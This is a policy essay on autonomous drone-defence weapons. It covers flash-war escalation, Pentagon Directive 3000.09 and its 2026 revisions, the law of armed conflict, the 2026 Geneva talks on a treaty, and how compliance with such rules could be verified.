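On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. Altmann and Sauer write that high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell faster than people can follow, played an essential role in this "flash crash". Circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading when prices move too fast, prevented further damage. A "flash war" would be the military equivalent, in which opposing automatic systems react to each other faster than leaders can intervene.

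Altmann and Sauer also give the example of a biology textbook on Amazon, which two sellers' pricing programs pushed to $23.7 million in 2011. Suppose one program always charges 27 per cent more than its competitor, and the competitor always charges 0.2 per cent less than the first. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they raise the price by almost 27 per cent a round. A $50 book would cost more than $20 million after 55 rounds. This is the same instability as in Richardson's equations, but it develops at computer speed.

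Altmann and Sauer imagine a military version in which two swarms are close together during a political crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and may lose its swarm if it doesn't act. One program mistakes sunlight on metal for a rocket flame and fires, and the other swarm fires back. During the Cold War, people had between ten minutes and several hours to check false warnings of nuclear attack, and they recognised them as false. Swarms would leave no time for such checks. No authority can impose circuit breakers on two armies, as a stock exchange can on all its traders.

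GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which the former Pentagon official focused on how two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control, affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. Speed alone might let a defender stop an attack and end the fighting, while loss of control might keep a fight going after both governments want it to stop. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but also make it lose sooner.

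He develops the point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, arguing that a government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may let local commanders use nuclear weapons or prepare to launch on the first warning. But he also gives reasons for doubt, since armed forces want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

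*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that the think tank RAND ran to explore escalation. The players had crewed and uncrewed forces in a conventional conflict and could choose how autonomously their systems operated. Some used the settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be bad at recognising when an opponent is trying to de-escalate.

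One wargame can show that such an outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and RAND called the work exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios. The finding about signals raises another problem for air defence. A commander who switches a base's guns to automatic during a crisis may only want protection, but an enemy who learns of the switch may take it as preparation for war.

### Defence that cannot strike back

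A flash war needs a loop in which each side's fire triggers fire from the other. The fighting escalates if each shot triggers more than one shot in reply on average, and dies out if it triggers fewer than one. Speed determines how soon either happens. If every shot triggers two in reply and each exchange takes five seconds, the twelfth exchange, a minute in, contains 4,096 shots. If every shot triggers only half a shot on average, the fighting ends after about two shots in total.

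For a short-range gun that fires at drones over its own base, that number should be close to zero. Its bullets land inside or near the fence, and the drones it destroys were already attacking. The enemy loses machines it expected to lose, but no people. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban on autonomous weapons, treat fixed defences that fire at incoming missiles and shells within tight limits as a separate case. Scharre also treats the immediate defence of ships, bases and vehicles as a limited area where speed already requires automation, and worries that automation will spread to the rest of war.

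Automatic counter-attack is very different. Altmann and Sauer note that some systems can already aim at the source of incoming fire, which makes defence harder to distinguish from attack. If software at a base traces twenty drones to a truck across the border and fires a missile at it, the missile may kill people there, and the other side's software may return fire. A third party could even provoke the exchange by launching drones from beside another army's barracks.

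Interceptor drones fall somewhere between guns and missiles. If one chases an attacker over a border, the defences on the other side may classify it as an attack. Two warships shadowing each other in a narrow strait have a similar problem, because each may have surveillance drones within range of the other's guns. If one ship's gun shoots down one of these drones by mistake, the other captain can still decide to do nothing, unless the captain's own ship has orders to return fire automatically.

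Short-range defences can still start a crisis by hitting an airliner or a friendly country's helicopter, but that crisis would unfold over hours or days, with people making the decisions. To keep such a crisis slow and under human control, a state can limit its guns' range and the time they spend in automatic mode, program interceptors to turn back at the border, and require a person's approval before firing at the place an attack came from. These limits work like circuit breakers, which Scharre told Rodriguez were vital. A state can adopt the limits without waiting for its rivals to agree.

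## What do laws and military rules allow?

The United States adopted some limits on autonomous weapons in 2012, when the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09. The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

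The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks explains, but even officials who work on drone defence have misread it. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that it required a human to authorise the engagement, and CSIS called him "simply wrong".

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael, in 2026) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before troops receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intends,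 and that its design takes account of the risk to anything that is not a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the need is urgent.

### The exemption for defending bases

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, an autonomous weapon that defends a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, does not need the senior review if:

- an operator supervises it and can stop it;
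- it selects and engages only "materiel targets", meaning equipment;
- it is for local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".

The weapon doesn't have to be on the base it protects, so a gun on a nearby hill would qualify. A separate clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, even if the attack isn't time-critical.

In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense already allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against saturation attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". American policy has therefore let a base under attack fire at drones without a person approving each target for 14 years, which is the narrow conclusion of the argument for autonomous defence. The department's directive already permits using a laser to protect the sleeping soldiers in Michael's example,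 provided an officer is awake to supervise.

The exemption removes only the senior review. The armed forces still have to test the weapon against an adaptive enemy, train its operators and have lawyers examine it. Officials are supposed to record why the exemption applies, and commanders may not use the weapon in other ways without approval. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive lists software errors, jamming, spoofing and decoys among possible causes of failure, so its drafters knew that an enemy would try to fool such weapons.

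The table applies the 2023 text to some uses that have come up in the debate.

| Use | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| A gun fires automatically at a mass attack on a base while an officer supervises | No |
| A jammer blocks drones' signals automatically | No, if it counts as non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment |
| A gun fires automatically at drones and nobody can stop it | Yes |
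| Software finds and attacks the crew that launched the drones | Yes |
| Weapons in orbit automatically defend the whole country against a missile | Probably, because this is hardly local defence |

A microwave weapon might also count as non-lethal and non-kinetic because it attacks circuits. It would then be exempt from the review even if nobody supervised it. That would be strange, since its pulse could damage a helicopter.

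The directive doesn't define a "time-critical" attack, which leaves the exemption open to a lot of interpretation. If the crew notices a single Shahed early, an officer can have plenty of time to approve the shot. But a commander who wants to leave the gun on automatic for a month could argue that the next attack might give less warning.

The other term, "operator-supervised", means that operators must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose a gun takes 3 seconds for each target and an officer needs 10 seconds to notice a mistake. The gun will have finished with three targets by then, which wastes only a few bursts if they were birds but is too late if one was a rescue helicopter. The same gun could therefore meet the definition at sea and fail it beside a hospital, unless the Pentagon decides that a stop button is enough to meet it.

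### The changes of 2026

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack, so it covers more than defence. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future predicts that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". People give the same reasons for automatic defence against swarms, but here they support a much broader conclusion.

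The sentence is a forecast and doesn't authorise anything. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds a warning against depending too heavily on AI output without human control. The Pentagon responded to the story by saying that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so that statement can be true only if the Phalanx doesn't count as AI.

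On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the policy should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. At a base, officials would then have to review the program that labels the tracks as well as the gun. This seems sensible, because even a well-made gun can fire at the wrong target if the program mislabels a track.

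A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with questions about it (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He objected to the 90-day deadline and to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". His most original concern is that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, so that the host country closes its bases to American forces. For example, an enemy could send drones towards a base along the path that airliners use. A commander could learn little about that danger from error rates measured on ordinary air traffic.

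The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text therefore seems to remain in force, although the Pentagon could have updated it without an announcement, as it did when it approved the April doctrine.

Congress may put parts of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would make the directive's review a legal requirement and define what human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could give engineers the real error rates they need to judge automatic fire. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,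 Autonomous Weapons Rules*, considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth has sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons. A memo he issued in late September 2026 gives lawyers about 10 days to review such a weapon once they have the necessary information. It also stops the armed forces from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a change creates a new risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, states that the rules on when troops may use these weapons stay the same.

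Much will depend on what counts as a change. Moving a gun from a desert to an airport should count as a new use, and retraining its classifier should count as a new configuration, even if the gun looks the same.

Officials who refuse a request must explain why in writing. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version dated 5 November also requires them to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". This is reasonable, because people can die when a defence fails to fire, as they did at Tower 22. But officials will be tempted to approve requests if they have to justify only refusals.

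Shorter reviews also rely on monitoring that may not happen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed the officials running 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The office that teaches those guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of autonomous weapons, and without monitoring nobody will find out how often a defence misidentifies harmless aircraft.

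### The law of armed conflict

A weapon that satisfies the Pentagon's policy must also satisfy the law of armed conflict, which already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three duties: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and to take feasible precautions to protect them. Some of these duties are easier to meet with a defence that fires only at drones than with other autonomous weapons.

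Distinction also applies to objects, and an armed enemy drone flying towards a base is clearly a military one. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries that autonomous weapons will not recognise a soldier who is wounded or wants to surrender, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). A drone has nobody aboard to surrender, so the main problem for air defence is that the software may mistake an airliner or helicopter for a drone. The law sets no permitted error rate. An honest mistake is not necessarily a violation, but a commander cannot claim to have made one after leaving a weapon on near an airport while knowing that it confuses descending airliners with missiles.

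Proportionality requires a judgement about value, because an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander expects. Suppose that shooting down a drone over a town has a one in 20 chance of killing a resident. Firing is easy to defend if the drone is heading for a barracks full of soldiers, but the commander might have to let it through if it is heading for an empty hangar.

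Software can apply such a judgement by subtracting a penalty for whatever is beneath each drone before it assigns the guns. But the law sets no formula for weighing a hangar against a life, so a person has to choose the penalty and be able to justify it. The choice is also difficult because a drone that nobody shoots down may miss the hangar and hit the town.

Precautions are reasonable steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, or cancelling an attack when the target turns out to be civilian. The steps that are feasible depend on the time available, so an officer can do less during a surprise attack. But the speed of the drones does not excuse a commander for skipping steps that there was time to take weeks earlier, such as asking a nearby hospital for its flight paths.

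These duties apply in war, while national law decides what guards at a base may do in peacetime. Drones have been appearing over American bases in peacetime too, and some may belong to hobbyists. Automatic fire is much harder to justify then, because the guards cannot assume that an unknown drone is attacking.

### What the Red Cross and campaigners want

The Red Cross does not think existing law is enough. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. A supervised gun that fires at drones would probably be legal under such a treaty, unless its classifier was too erratic for anyone to predict what the gun would fire at.

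The owners of an automatic defence system might still dislike the restrictions. A rule that confined automatic fire to places without civilians would hardly affect a ship far out at sea, but it would prevent a base beside a town from using automatic fire at all. A time limit or a requirement for human supervision would be much easier for the base to accept.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. It has treated the Phalanx and Iron Dome as unproblematic in the past, so it would probably accept a supervised defence against drones.

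America's allies have their own standards. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither standard requires a person to approve each target, and British warships already carry the Phalanx, a gun system that can engage targets without such approval.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

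The talks cover lethal weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A gun in automatic mode seems to fit this description, though a government could argue that a gun aimed only at uncrewed drones isn't lethal. The Swiss president of the conference said that further work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. A counter-swarm defence seems better suited to regulation than prohibition, but the states have not decided.

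The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Russia obstructed stricter limits, according to LB.ua. The parties agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument, which they could still make binding afterwards. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses a weaker verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

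The United States also opposed binding rules, and before the conference it had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. It may want to keep other autonomous weapons, or it may doubt, as Michael did in the Anthropic dispute, that anyone can write an exception for defence that will still work in 20 years. It can hardly fear that a treaty like the one the Red Cross proposes would leave its bases helpless, since its directive already permits supervised defence against swarms.

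Russia obstructed the proposal for binding rules but, like every other state, is still subject to the ordinary law of armed conflict. That law allows defenders to fire automatically at incoming drones if they meet the three duties. Israel also opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Ukraine took a different view. LB.ua counts it among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one. No country has faced more long-range drones, yet Ukraine's government evidently doesn't think a treaty would stop it from defending itself. The Red Cross's proposal would do little to restrict Ukraine's present defence, since people still choose when to launch most of its interceptors.

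China's position is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting, mentions China together with Ukraine and the European states. This is weak evidence that China was open to a protocol, and it is unclear how China would want one to treat air defence.

| Rule or proposal | Supervised gun that fires only at drones | The same gun with nobody able to stop it |
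|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed, with no senior review if it defends a base against a saturation attack | Allowed after senior review |
| Law of armed conflict | Allowed if it meets the three duties | The same test, but harder to meet |
| Red Cross proposal | Probably allowed, with restrictions | Doubtful, and banned if its effects are unpredictable |
| Stop Killer Robots' proposal | Probably allowed, with restrictions | Probably banned |
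| Instrument under the 1980 convention | Undecided | Undecided |

### Objects and people

An exception for air defence needs a clear rule about what the weapon may fire at. "Objects, not people" leaves unclear whether it may fire at objects with people inside, such as the airliner on Iran Air Flight 655. The directive's term "materiel" has the same weakness, because a crewed helicopter is also materiel.

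Ukrainian officials say that software on the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia selected propane tanks at a petrol station as its target. If they are right, a ban on weapons that target people might not have covered the strike, although the law of armed conflict already protects civilian petrol stations and their customers.

A narrower rule would allow automatic fire only at uncrewed weapons in flight. That would exclude the petrol station and, if the software identified them correctly, the airliner and the helicopter. Engineers could add a size limit, since an aircraft two or three metres across is very unlikely to carry a pilot. Automatic fire would then not cover large uncrewed aircraft such as the 11-ton Jiu Tian, but a defender has more time to consider a few big aircraft than a hundred small ones. Sensors can misjudge size, so the rule would reduce mistakes but not eliminate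 them.

### Defence and attack

A weapon can be defensive in a single engagement even when it is part of an attack. The directive's exemption applies to the individual engagement, not the campaign, so it covers a gun on an invading tank that defends the crew by shooting down an incoming drone. This is reasonable, since the crew is in equal danger from the drone whichever army started the war.

The exemption from senior review is less reasonable when the target is on the ground. According to Breaking Defense, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks the 2023 text made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, because weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles are exempt if they target equipment. If such a robot entered a village and returned fire at an enemy machine gun, it would arguably be defending itself against equipment, but it would also kill the soldiers holding the gun. Limiting the exemption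 to defence against weapons in flight would close this gap as well.

### Can anyone check?

Even if a rule is well written, outside inspectors may be unable to verify compliance, because they cannot tell from looking at a weapon such as the Altius which orders its crew will follow.

Even after an attack, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or the drone chose the target. A 2021 UN report said that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters with the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, without a data link between the drone and an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its targets itself. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a person carries out the drone's precision strikes.

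Inspectors could check physical limits more easily. They can see where a gun stands and estimate its range. A mechanical stop could also prevent it from pointing less than 5 degrees above the horizon, so that it could not fire at people on flat ground around it. But this would weaken the defence against low-flying drones:

greatest firing distance = height of the drone above the gun ÷ tan(5°)

With the stop, the gun could not aim at a drone flying 30 metres above it until the drone came within about 340 metres. The stop would make no difference against a Shahed flying at 1,000 metres, because the gun could aim at it from more than 11 kilometres away, far beyond the gun's range. A base that expects quadcopters would probably reject the stop, while one that faces only high-flying drones could accept it with little loss of protection.

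The target records in the Senate bill could help with the software, because after an incident a government could show them to investigators as evidence that its gun had fired at a drone heading for the base. But the government could also alter the records, and few governments would give their enemies a file that shows how their classifier works.

States sometimes accept rules that they cannot verify well. They agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers in 1995. When talks on landmines stalled, governments that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the UN process. The United States never ratified it, but gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles, as WGCU notes. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same route, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October 2026. Violations would be harder to expose than with landmines,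 which stay in the ground, because a crew can switch a gun back to manual before inspectors arrive.
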